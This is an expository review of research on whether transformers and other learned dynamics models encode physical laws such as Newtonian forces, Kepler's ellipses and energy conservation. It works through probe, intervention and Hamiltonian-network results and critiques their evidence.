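A network that receives coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on simpler data, with planets orbiting a fixed Sun and $GM = 1$. The semi-major axes ranged from 0.5 to 2, and the eccentricities went up to 0.8, where 0 is a circle and values near 1 are very elongated ellipses. Each trajectory had 100 positions at intervals of 0.2.

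The continuous network received 50 positions and predicted the next 50 in a rollout. Its errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this problem because every output has to be one of the bins. The remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the target exact, similar to the noise added to velocities when training the particle simulators. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave the best rollouts.

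Networks that used continuous coordinates beat those that used tokens at every amount of training data when the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned. Without noise, the continuous networks lost to the best token networks when data were plentiful, which may explain the earlier result.

### Ellipses from a hundred positions

Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They probed every layer and reported the best score for each quantity. The ellipse quantities were the two semi-axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the Sun.

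| Quantity | $R^2$, context length 2 | $R^2$, context length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force (size and components) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the force scores fell and the ellipse scores rose as the context grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian network and a long context produces a Keplerian one.

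*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network whose activations follow one of Kepler's laws. The network was trained on simulated positions and velocities, and the frequencies in its activations varied as the semi-major axis to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. The analysis tested for this relation in one training run, so it leaves open whether the network also encoded forces.

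### What two positions leave to calculate

The case for a Newtonian network at context length 2 is weaker than the score of 0.999 suggests. A Newtonian network would apply the two-position formula for a short time step $h$:

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + h^2\,\vec a(\vec r_i).$$

The terms $2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1}$ continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network receives both positions, so it has little left to learn except how the acceleration depends on position.

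For example, suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 has just moved from $(0.9801, -0.1987)$ to $(1, 0)$, with $h = 0.2$. Straight-line motion would take it to $(1.0199, 0.1987)$, but it arrives at $(0.9801, 0.1987)$. The difference in $x$ is −0.0399, and dividing by $h^2 = 0.04$ gives −0.997. The true acceleration is −1. Training this network on the next position is therefore close to training it on the force.

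A linear probe may then find the force even if the network didn't use it to make the prediction. If a layer contains the two input positions and the predicted one, a weighted sum of them is nearly the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's rule against counting trivial consequences of the output applies here. Running the same probes on a network with random weights would be another useful control, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing this.

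The score also depends mostly on the strongest forces. In these orbits the planet's distance from the Sun ranges from 0.1 to 3.6, so the force per unit mass ranges from 100 down to about 0.08. Since $R^2$ is based on squared errors, a probe could score 0.999 and still predict the weak forces far from the Sun poorly.

The formula fails near the Sun. At a distance of 0.1, $h^2 a$ is 4, so the formula would move the planet 40 times its distance from the Sun in one step. A network that predicts well there must be using another method. With $GM$ known, two positions, the time between them and the direction of travel determine the whole ellipse, so even a network with a context of 2 could compute the ellipse and predict positions along it.

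Intervening on the encoded force could help decide between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues used only probes. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show that a probe may reveal little about a model's predictions. They gave a controller the exact state of a cart with a pole attached, then added random errors to the model that predicted the next state. The probe's $R^2$ stayed at 1 while the controller got worse at swinging the pole upright. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle unfamiliar conditions better, but they don't test this.

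Even straight-line motion is somewhat difficult for a transformer to predict. At constant velocity, the next position is $2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1}$, which needs one positive and one negative weight, but a single attention head combines its inputs with positive weights. In *Physics 1*, Ziming Liu found that a one-layer, one-head network could only approximate the formula. A larger transformer can compute it more easily, because one head can supply the latest position and another can subtract the earlier one.

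### A star whose mass never changes

A context of 2 is enough only because $GM$ is always 1. If the Sun's mass doubled, the motion of a planet at a distance of 1 should bend by 0.08 in each step, but two positions would not show the change, so the network would presumably still apply 0.04. A third position would solve this, since three positions give an acceleration, and multiplying its size by $r^2$ gives $GM$.

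*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) reports the same effect in simulated series where each value depends on the previous two. A network trained on one such process came close to the lowest possible error with two past values. A network trained on many processes needed far more past values, because it also had to identify the process. When it was given a separate stretch of the same series to identify the process from, two recent values were enough again. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold in mass, so their transformer could likewise benefit from a longer history.

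The long-context network also made better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. If each position has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part of the formula has an error of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\sigma$. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this error.

In chaotic systems a short context may work better. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested transformers on the logistic map, a formula that calculates each value from the one before. With a context of four values, the transformer's predictions repeated with the correct period in 73.7 per cent of cases, against 24.5 per cent with 255 values. However, 255 values was far longer than the sequences it had trained on, so the difference may not be due to context length alone.

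### Adding physics to the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and the long context and added physics in other ways. Their transformers learned from 100,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. They then received 32 frames from each of 16 new systems and predicted the next 128. The additions were:

- Angular-momentum supervision. During training, an extra output has to report the planet's angular momentum. The network doesn't use this output to predict positions, so it can help only by changing the shared weights.
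- Pairwise geometry. A small added network proposes each body's next displacement as a weighted sum of its separation from the other body and their relative motion. The weights depend only on quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, so the proposal is equivariant and rotates with the system.
- A temporal objective. Given a body's next displacement, the network has to predict how its own activations for that body will change.

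The table gives the squared position error, with the standard deviation across three training runs with different random seeds. Drift is the average change in angular momentum from its value at the start of the forecast, divided by a fixed scale for each system.

| Network | Position error (AU²) | Angular-momentum drift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.076 ± 1.639 | 0.92 |
| Plain + angular momentum | 0.144 ± 0.074 | 0.47 |
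| Relative coordinates | 0.203 ± 0.086 | 0.45 |
| Relative + temporal objective | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise geometry | 0.063 ± 0.029 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise + temporal objective | 0.144 ± 0.044 | 0.53 |

Most of the plain network's error comes from one bad run. In three runs, its errors were 2.97, 0.18 and 0.08, compared with 0.22, 0.15 and 0.07 with angular-momentum supervision. Over five runs, supervision lowered the mean error from 0.86 to 0.14, but the median only from 0.18 to 0.13.

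The benefit may not come from conservation either. As a control, Christou and colleagues trained the extra output on a quantity of similar size that isn't conserved. Angular momentum gave a lower error than this control in only three of five runs. The angular-momentum labels also contain information about velocities and masses that the plain network didn't receive. When both versions received velocities and masses as inputs, supervision again helped in three of five runs.

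To test the geometry, they built another network of almost the same size without the built-in rotation rule. On the ordinary test systems, the geometric network was better in only two of five runs. Averaged over 12 rotated versions of the test, it was better in four of five, with a mean error of 0.113, compared with 0.241 for the other network. In a follow-up with four new runs of the relative network, the mean error was higher with the temporal objective (0.238) than without it (0.125), even though the objective's weight had been chosen on validation data.

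None of these networks learned that planets in the simulations don't attract one another. Adding a second planet should leave the forecast for the first unchanged, but the relative network's error on a separate test rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about the same as predicting that the planet stays still. The pairwise network's error rose from 0.62 to more than 12,000 when the new planet was 90 degrees away. The networks had trained only on systems with one planet, so this case was unfamiliar, but it is easy to predict with a force law.

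### Do better forecasts bring better forces?

Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration to the relative and pairwise networks, with and without the temporal objective. The probes' squared errors were about 99 per cent of those from always predicting zero, so acceleration was not linearly readable even from networks that forecast well.

They also fine-tuned the networks on 25 known forces from each of 16 orbits (the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, each sampled at two time intervals). The table gives the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The networks received no further training for the two changed conditions.

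| Network | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Plain + angular momentum | 0.363 | 0.223 | 0.347 |
| Plain + force supervision | 0.280 | 0.151 | 0.215 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Relative + temporal objective | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |
| Pairwise geometry | 0.246 | 0.341 | 0.235 |

The temporal objective gave the best force directions, but its cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. These results come from one pretraining run per network, and the scores varied widely between orbits. Over five runs, the small advantage of angular-momentum supervision disappeared (0.289 against 0.294 for the plain network). The Sun is also about 100 times heavier than the heaviest star in pretraining.

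A moderate cosine doesn't require much knowledge of gravity. Christou and colleagues took networks pretrained with force supervision and the temporal objective, and replaced each network's predictions on one elongated orbit with a single constant arrow. The average cosine rose slightly, from 0.373 to 0.388. A planet on such an orbit spends most of its time far from the star and on the same side of it, so one direction is roughly right for much of the orbit.

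### Learned mechanics from images

Christou and colleagues gave a separate network, Physics-JEPA, a more direct way to use physics. It receives two images of a moving object, such as a pendulum, and estimates the angle $q$ and angular velocity $v$. It then learns a potential energy $V(q)$ and calculates the motion from

$$\dot q = v, \qquad \dot v = -\frac{dV}{dq},$$

where the dots mean rates of change. This resembles a Hamiltonian network, which also derives motion from a learned energy. The baseline predicts visual features frame by frame and decodes the angle from them.

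Over 400 steps (20 seconds), Physics-JEPA reduced the typical angle error for a simple pendulum from the baseline's 0.88 radians to 0.22. For a damped pendulum, which gradually loses energy, the error fell from 1.13 to 0.045 radians. However, Physics-JEPA learned from simulated accelerations, which the baseline did not receive. A matched control with the same labels and the same method of calculating the motion predicted acceleration directly instead of deriving it from an energy. Its error for the simple pendulum was 0.248 radians, compared with 0.215 for the energy version over the same five runs. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the learned energy.

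Training with a fixed constant limits this network too. A pendulum's acceleration is $-(g/L)\sin q$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $L$ is the pendulum's length, and every training pendulum had $g/L = 9.81$. When the researchers made the pendulum 1.5 times as long without changing its appearance, Physics-JEPA's error was 0.99 radians, worse than the baseline's 0.90.

They then let the energy-based network adjust a single multiplier on its acceleration to fit 32 observed frames of pendulums with various values of $g/L$. When the network was given the true angles and velocities, its forecast error fell from 0.72 to 0.0013 radians, so the function it had learned was nearly right except for a constant multiplier. When the angles and velocities came from images, the estimated constant was off by 24 per cent on average and the error fell only from 0.75 to 0.62.

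### Conservation without accuracy

A model can conserve energy and still put an object in the wrong place. Suppose a predicted planet moves around a circle 2 per cent too fast. Its energy and angular momentum stay constant, but after 25 orbits it is on the opposite side of the Sun from the real planet. In *Physics 2*, Liu saw a more extreme case in a tokenized transformer trained on circular motion. The object stayed close to the correct circle but eventually began jumping around it. The length of the rollouts may have contributed to the jumping, since some reached step 100 and the training trajectories had only 50 steps.

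Christou and colleagues found similar mismatches. For a mass on a spring, deriving the motion from a learned energy reduced energy drift about tenfold but changed the position error by less than 0.03 per cent. In another test, pendulum models learned from angles decoded from images and then predicted the motion of a longer pendulum. The energy-based model had less energy drift than the one that predicted acceleration directly, but a larger angle error (0.97 against 0.68 radians).

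The planetary results show the same pattern. Pairwise geometry lowered the relative network's position error but raised its drift, while adding the temporal objective to the pairwise network raised the error and lowered the drift. Rounding may be partly responsible, because Christou and colleagues estimated velocities from positions rounded to bins of 0.014 AU. At the shorter time interval, moving one position by one bin can change the estimated speed by 0.38 AU per year. A planet 1 AU from a star of 0.01 solar masses moves at only 0.63 AU per year, so rounding could produce much of the drift in the table. It can't explain the pendulum and spring results, which use continuous values.

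### How much of the law do the assumptions supply?

Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn the underlying law without helpful assumptions, but that these assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". Smoothness, stability and dependence on recent positions are general assumptions that suit much of classical mechanics. Nothing built into the short-context network specified that gravity points at the Sun or weakens with the square of distance.

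But the set-up supplied much of the answer. A context of 2 builds in the fact that the law relates acceleration to the current state, which is a large part of what Newton contributed. The fixed Sun and constant $GM$ removed mass from the problem. The network only had to fit a smooth function of position to accelerations that anyone could calculate from the data by subtraction. It seems to have learned how acceleration varies with position for one star, but it had no opportunity to learn how acceleration depends on the star's mass, or that the same rule applies to other systems. The word "impossible" also goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that these transformers did not encode the force precisely when they had long contexts.

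Ziming Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that when the only task is to predict orbits, several different world models can do equally well. Liu considers hard limits on context undesirable for tasks that need long-term consistency, such as video generation, and suggests making only some attention heads local. Liu also suggests training on more varied motion, because continuing an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic systems, whereas Newton's laws cover both.

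## What calculations do transformers use to continue a trajectory?

A transformer trained on planets orbiting stars of many masses can adapt to a new star only by using the planet positions in its input. Adapting to a new system this way, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning. To find out what a network calculates when it does this, researchers have mostly studied systems simpler than orbits, where they can list the plausible methods in advance and test for each one.

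### Three ways to move a spring forward

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, chose the harmonic oscillator, which describes a mass on a spring:

$$\ddot x + 2\gamma\dot x + \omega_0^2 x = 0.$$

Here $x$ is the displacement, $\gamma$ the damping and $\omega_0$ the natural frequency. The transformer received a series of positions and velocities at equal time steps and predicted the next pair. The frequency and the time step $\Delta t$ varied between series, and the input included neither.

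If we write the state as $z = (x, v)$, the equation becomes $\dot z = Az$, where $A$ is a 2 × 2 matrix containing $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$. The researchers considered three standard methods for computing the next state from the current one. Each requires an intermediate, a quantity that is in neither the input nor the answer.

| Method | Formula | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | $z_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \alpha_j z_{n-j} + \sum_{j=-1}^{k} \beta_j A\Delta t\, z_{n-j}$ | $A\Delta t$ |
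| Taylor expansion | $z_{n+1} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{(A\Delta t)^j}{j!}\, z_n$ | $(A\Delta t)^j$ |
| Matrix exponential | $z_{n+1} = e^{A\Delta t} z_n$ | $e^{A\Delta t}$ |

The multistep method combines several states and their rates of change, with fixed weights $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. The Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds smaller and smaller corrections. The matrix exponential is the sum of all those corrections, so it is exact for a step of any length. Without damping, it gives

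$$x_{n+1} = \cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n + \frac{\sin(\omega_0\Delta t)}{\omega_0}\,v_n,$$

$$v_{n+1} = -\omega_0\sin(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n + \cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,v_n.$$

If $\omega_0 = 2$, $\Delta t = 0.5$, the position is 0.5 and the velocity is 1, then $\omega_0\Delta t = 1$ and the exact next position is $0.5403 \times 0.5 + 0.4207 \times 1 = 0.691$. A Taylor expansion up to the cubic term gives 0.667, and a common two-step multistep formula (Adams–Bashforth) gives 0.905. With a step of 0.05, the three answers are 0.5474, 0.5474 and 0.5476, so the methods are much easier to tell apart when the step is long. In the undamped experiments, the steps ranged up to a full period of the oscillation.

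### Four criteria

The researchers developed their criteria on an easier task, linear regression. The network receives pairs of numbers related by $y = wx$, with a new $w$ for each series, and predicts $y$ for the next $x$. An undamped spring's acceleration depends on its position in the same way, with $w = -\omega_0^2$. Even in this task, the network might never calculate $w$, because it could find $y_2$ by multiplying $y_1$ by $x_2/x_1$ instead of multiplying $w = y_1/x_1$ by $x_2$.

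The criteria for saying that a network uses a method are:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. The third involves no intervention, so calling it causal overstates the evidence. They trained 25 transformers of different sizes on the regression task and tried to make each one behave as if $w$ were 0.5. This worked in four networks, partly worked in five and failed in 16.

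They then trained 25 transformers on undamped springs. The table gives the scores for undamped springs first, then for underdamped springs, which swing while gradually losing energy.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding ($R^2$) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
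| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Successful interventions | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with activations reconstructed from the intermediate alone. They counted a success if the network still predicted better than always guessing the average. The matrix exponential succeeded in 18 of 25 networks and the other two methods in 11. This is a lenient test, but the matrix exponential also gave errors about ten times smaller than the other methods did. The researchers also altered $\Delta t$ or $\omega_0$ in the reconstruction, and the network's outputs followed the altered spring best when the reconstruction used the matrix exponential.

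For undamped springs, this is good evidence for the matrix exponential over the two alternatives. The scores of those alternatives may even be by-products, since artificial activations built only from $e^{A\Delta t}$ produced similar encoding and variation scores for them. But the list of candidates was short. Another exact method is

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}.$$

In the example, the previous position was −0.151, and the formula again gives 0.691. The formula's only intermediate value is $\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)$, which fills two of the four entries of the matrix exponential. A network that used this formula could therefore pass some of the tests for the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out that the transformers use other methods alongside the one they found.

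The damped results are much weaker. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The time steps were at most a thirteenth of an undamped period, so the methods nearly coincided, and the researchers also suggest that the network may have used a method outside their list. Still, transformers trained only on underdamped springs could also predict overdamped ones, which return to rest without swinging, and this suggests a general procedure. The exact formula for underdamped springs contains sines and cosines and the one for overdamped springs doesn't, so a network that had memorised the underdamped formula should have failed.

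### Fitting the matrix to the observations

A network can obtain the matrix without knowing the frequency or the time step. The matrix has four entries, and each observed step from one state to the next supplies two equations, so three successive states are normally enough. With more states, the natural choice is the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_t \lVert M z_t - z_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

*Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified attention layer, applied repeatedly, can carry out this fit. On each pass, the layer compares its current predictions for the observed steps with the states that followed, and uses the differences to correct the predictions. This is equivalent to adjusting $M$ by gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights. On unseen linear systems with eight variables, more passes gave more accurate forecasts.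 The proof makes the oscillator result more plausible, but ordinary transformers may do something else.

A single attention head struggles with straight-line motion, which needs weights of opposite sign, and it struggles with some springs for the same reason. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found that one head could reproduce a stiff, lightly damped spring, which needs two negative weights, but not a spring a quarter as stiff, which needs weights of opposite sign. Adding a second head allowed the model to reproduce the softer spring.

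They also connected two masses with springs and showed a transformer the position of only one. The transformer missed the system's two frequencies when given three past positions but found both when given four. The system's state consists of four numbers (two positions and two velocities), so the fourth position supplied the missing information.

### Copying from the context

Chaotic systems have no single matrix that carries every state forward, and some forecasting models use a much cruder method for them. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos, a transformer pretrained on time series, often forecasts like their simple copying program, which finds the earlier stretch of the series that best matches the most recent one and repeats what followed it. They call this context parroting.

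Suppose the readings are 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 2.1 and 5.1, and the program searches for the earlier pair closest to the last two. It finds 2 and 5, so it forecasts 9, 4, 1, 2.1, 5.1 and then repeats that sequence. Language models contain circuits called induction heads that do something similar with text. After a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head predicts "B". Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is why models trained on text can forecast physical measurements at all.

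Copying also explains why language models predict dynamical systems better when given a longer context. In 2024, Toni Liu, Nicolas Boullé and colleagues reported that the models' one-step errors fall as a power of the context length. In the paper's title, they credit the models with learning "governing principles". But the error of Zhang and Gilpin's copying program also falls as a power of the context length, because a longer context covers the system's range of motion more densely and so contains a closer match. If the motion fills a region of dimension $d$, the error falls roughly as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length. For $d = 2$, a context four times as long halves the error. This kind of improvement is therefore not evidence that a model has found the governing equations.

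Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reached a similar rule by simplifying DynaMix, a forecasting model with about 10,000 parameters. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau),$$

where $c_\tau$ is the point in the context nearest to the current state $z_t$, and $c_{\tau+1}$ is the point that followed it. If the nearest point is 2.0, the next one is 5.0 and the current state is 2.1, then $\alpha = 0$ gives 5.0, which is pure copying. With $\alpha = 1.5$ the answer is 5.15. The gap between the forecast and the context has grown, as small differences do in a chaotic system.

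A two-parameter version was competitive with far larger models on chaotic, cyclic and real-world data. When Hemmer and colleagues fitted it to predict one step ahead, it often reduced to copying. It produced chaotic motion only when they chose the parameters to match long-run statistics.

### Evidence of more general skill

Copying can't explain all of Chronos's forecasts. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos beats their copying program when the context is short, perhaps because Chronos is good at continuing a local trend.

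Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a transformer, Panda, on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems made by altering and combining 129 known ones. They tested it on about 9,300 others derived from 20 systems kept out of training. Panda made better short-term forecasts than Chronos and several other pretrained models. It also forecast a real double pendulum, the posture of a crawling worm and a network of electronic circuits better than a version of Chronos fine-tuned on Panda's training data. All its training systems followed ordinary differential equations, but it could also forecast a flame front and the flow behind a cylinder, which follow partial differential equations.

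The most informative experiment kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the number of systems, from about 156 with 128 trajectories each to about 20,000 with one trajectory each. Panda's error on unseen systems fell as the number of training systems grew, which suggests that it learned something many chaotic systems share. However, the main comparison omits the copying program, the obvious alternative. Panda's long forecasts also drift towards the average, and after 3,072 steps the fine-tuned Chronos matched the systems' long-run distribution slightly better.

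In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) studied how such transfer works. They trained small two-layer transformers on one system each and had them forecast a different one from readings of a single variable. The results suggest that the transformers build something like a table of transition probabilities. For example, if a particular short run of readings has occurred ten times in the context, and a higher value followed it seven times, the estimated probability that a higher value comes next is 0.7.

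Two findings support this account. The slowest patterns of change implied by the transformers' predictions closely matched those of the true system, and the error fell with context length at the rate expected from counting. The transformers also behaved as if they used longer runs of readings for systems with more variables, though the input never included that number. Unlike parroting, which copies one earlier episode, this method pools many, but it is still a statistical summary of where the system goes and needs no equation.

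### Energy in a language model

Song, Bae and colleagues (*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, 2025) tested whether a language model represents physical quantities when it continues a trajectory. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the positions of three masses joined by springs as text. At each new step, the model received the true positions of two masses and predicted the position of the third. Its predictions improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps.

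Some of the model's activations correlated with kinetic, potential and total energy, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlations grew stronger with the length of the history. Song and colleagues also estimated how much each activation contributed to the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more strongly with energy tended to contribute more. Activations that correlated with the third mass's position did not show this pattern, so the model was probably not just copying numbers from its input.

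But the model can't have computed the energy itself, because the masses and spring constants varied between trajectories and weren't included in the input. Multiplying every mass and spring constant by ten would leave the positions unchanged but make the energy ten times greater. The activations may instead track something related to energy, such as the size and speed of the oscillations.

The correlation with total energy is also weak evidence, because total energy is constant along each trajectory and the analysis used only 20 successful trajectories. If 5,000 unrelated activations each stayed constant along a trajectory, the best of them would correlate with the 20 energies at about 0.7 by chance. The researchers compared energy with random numbers of similar size, but this rules out chance only if they used a single random number for each trajectory. Kinetic and potential energy change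 over time, so this is less of a problem for them. Song and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations changed the forecasts. The failed forecasts they used for comparison had mostly collapsed to a nearly constant value.

### When is a solver a law?

The matrix exponential is closer to a law than a copied stretch of data is. It works for any starting position and velocity, and the same procedure works for any frequency. It also contains the spring's acceleration per unit of displacement, $-\omega_0^2$, which equals the entry that turns position into velocity divided by the entry that turns velocity into position. In the worked example, these entries are −1.683 and 0.421, so the ratio is −4.

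The matrix does not separate that number into its causes. For a spring of stiffness $k$ and a mass $m$, $\omega_0^2 = k/m$, and the trajectory determines only the ratio. An electrical circuit with the same frequency can have the same matrix, despite having no spring or moving mass. In Newtonian mechanics, doubling the mass halves $\omega_0^2$, so in the example the next position would be 0.839 instead of 0.691. A network that only fits matrices would need data on the heavier mass's motion before it could predict this.

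The method is also limited to linear systems. A pendulum is nearly linear for small swings, but when it swings out to 90 degrees its period is about 18 per cent longer, and a matrix fitted to small swings would miss the change. Lai, Bao and colleagues extend their method to nonlinear systems by fitting the matrix to nonlinear functions of the state, but how well this works then depends on which functions are chosen.

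Forecasting more of the same trajectory can't show whether a model uses a fitted matrix or knowledge of forces and masses. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing models on tasks that copying can't solve, such as inferring an unmeasured parameter or predicting a kind of behaviour absent from the context. Control is another possible test, because a controller has to allow for the effect of a force. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to imitate an expert controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The transformers could stabilise unfamiliar carts and poles after seeing only how they moved with no force applied, and generally did better after seeing more of this motion.

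Even this doesn't require the network to find the masses. Without friction, a cart and pole that are both ten times heavier move in the same way until something pushes them, and then they respond a tenth as much. The transformer can't detect that difference from unforced motion, so it must rely on the range of systems it trained on or on a control rule that tolerates error in the masses. If the context included a few known pushes, the network would have enough information to identify the masses, and researchers could test directly whether it does.

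## Do learned dynamics models respect conserved quantities?

An undamped spring keeps the same energy forever, and the exact matrix that carries its state forward preserves that energy without ever calculating it. A claim that a model "has learned conservation of energy" can therefore mean several things:

- The predictions conserve energy. To measure this, researchers run a rollout, calculate the true energy from the predicted positions and velocities at each step, and see how far it moves from its starting value.
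- The activations encode energy. Researchers test this with probes and interventions.
- The architecture enforces conservation. This follows from the equations of the design, so researchers can prove it before any training.

None of these guarantees the others. A model that predicts no change in any position or velocity conserves energy perfectly but has learned nothing. Liao and Cao's pendulum network encoded the energy, but changing the encoded value did not shift its predictions accordingly. An architecture can also enforce conservation of a quantity that isn't the energy.

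### Energy by construction

The best-known design of this kind comes from Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. An ordinary network might receive an object's position $q$ and momentum $p$ (mass times velocity) and output how fast each is changing. A Hamiltonian network outputs a single number, $H(q,p)$, and the program obtains the rates of change from its derivatives:

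$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

William Hamilton introduced these equations in the 19th century, with $H$ as the total energy. Training adjusts the network until the derivatives match the observed rates of change, without ever giving it the energy.

Conservation then follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

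Under Hamilton's equations, the two terms in $dH/dt$ cancel for any smooth function $H$ of position and momentum, so even an untrained Hamiltonian network with random weights conserves its own $H$, apart from small errors in the numerical solver.

The conserved function may therefore be the wrong one. For example, a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1 has true energy $\tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$, but a network might learn $H = \tfrac12(1.21\,q^2 + p^2)$. If the mass starts at rest at $q = 1$, the learned energy stays at 0.605. When the mass passes through $q = 0$, $p^2$ is 1.21, so the true energy has risen from 0.5 to 0.605. The true energy oscillates between these values for the whole rollout, and the mass oscillates 10 per cent too fast.

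Greydanus and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a Hamiltonian network on a simulated spring and a simulated pendulum, using 25 short, noisy trajectories of each. The two networks made similar errors in predicting rates of change, but the Hamiltonian network kept the true energy much closer to constant in rollouts. For two bodies attracting each other, its energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's. Its predicted orbits still drifted away from the correct ones, but more slowly.

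A Hamiltonian network was trained on measurements of a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction. The network still kept the energy roughly constant, because its design cannot represent friction.

### Where the advantage comes from

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether conservation explains these results. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output the rates of change directly and pass them to a numerical solver. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the trajectories of simulated pendulums better. But networks of the two kinds with the same trajectory error also had about the same error in the true energy, so the Hamiltonian networks conserved energy better only to the extent that they predicted better.

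Training fixes only the slopes of $H$, and Gruver and colleagues point out that small slope errors can add up to a large error in $H$ itself. In their experiments, the energy error of both kinds of network grew in proportion to time. However, if the slope error is at most $\delta$ throughout a region of width $D$, the true energy of a Hamiltonian network's rollout can't change by more than $\delta D$ while the rollout stays in that region, however long it lasts. The steady growth suggests that the rollouts ended before reaching this limit, or that the slope errors were larger away from the training data.

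The researchers then added the Hamiltonian network's assumptions to neural ODEs one at a time. Penalising departures from Hamiltonian structure brought no real benefit. They closed most of the gap with a simpler change, setting the rate of change of position equal to the velocity and having the network supply only the acceleration.

Most of the remaining gap came from the choice of coordinates. For a chain of pendulums described by angles, the energy formula is much shorter than the acceleration formulas, so a network that learns the energy has an easier function to fit. For pendulums joined by springs and described by ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the formulas are about equally complicated, and the Hamiltonian network lost its advantage. In Christou and colleagues' pendulum experiments, predicting acceleration directly worked nearly as well as deriving it from a learned energy, which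 fits this account. The pattern isn't universal, since the plain neural ODE did best on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, two of the three additional systems.

Gruver and colleagues also tested simulated robots, whose energy changes as motors act and feet hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on all of them, while the networks restricted to predicting acceleration did best. The most useful assumption was that forces change velocities. This is part of Newton's second law and holds even when energy isn't conserved.

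Results from images are similarly mixed. In *Which priors matter?*, Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021) made 17 datasets of image sequences or similar data. Each model estimated a state from five frames, learned to reproduce 60 frames, and then had to keep predicting for much longer. The score is the fraction of the test sequence that passes before the predicted image becomes clearly wrong. The table compares a Hamiltonian network with a neural ODE trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time.

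| System | Hamiltonian, forwards | Hamiltonian, backwards | Neural ODE, forwards | Neural ODE, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Pendulum | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
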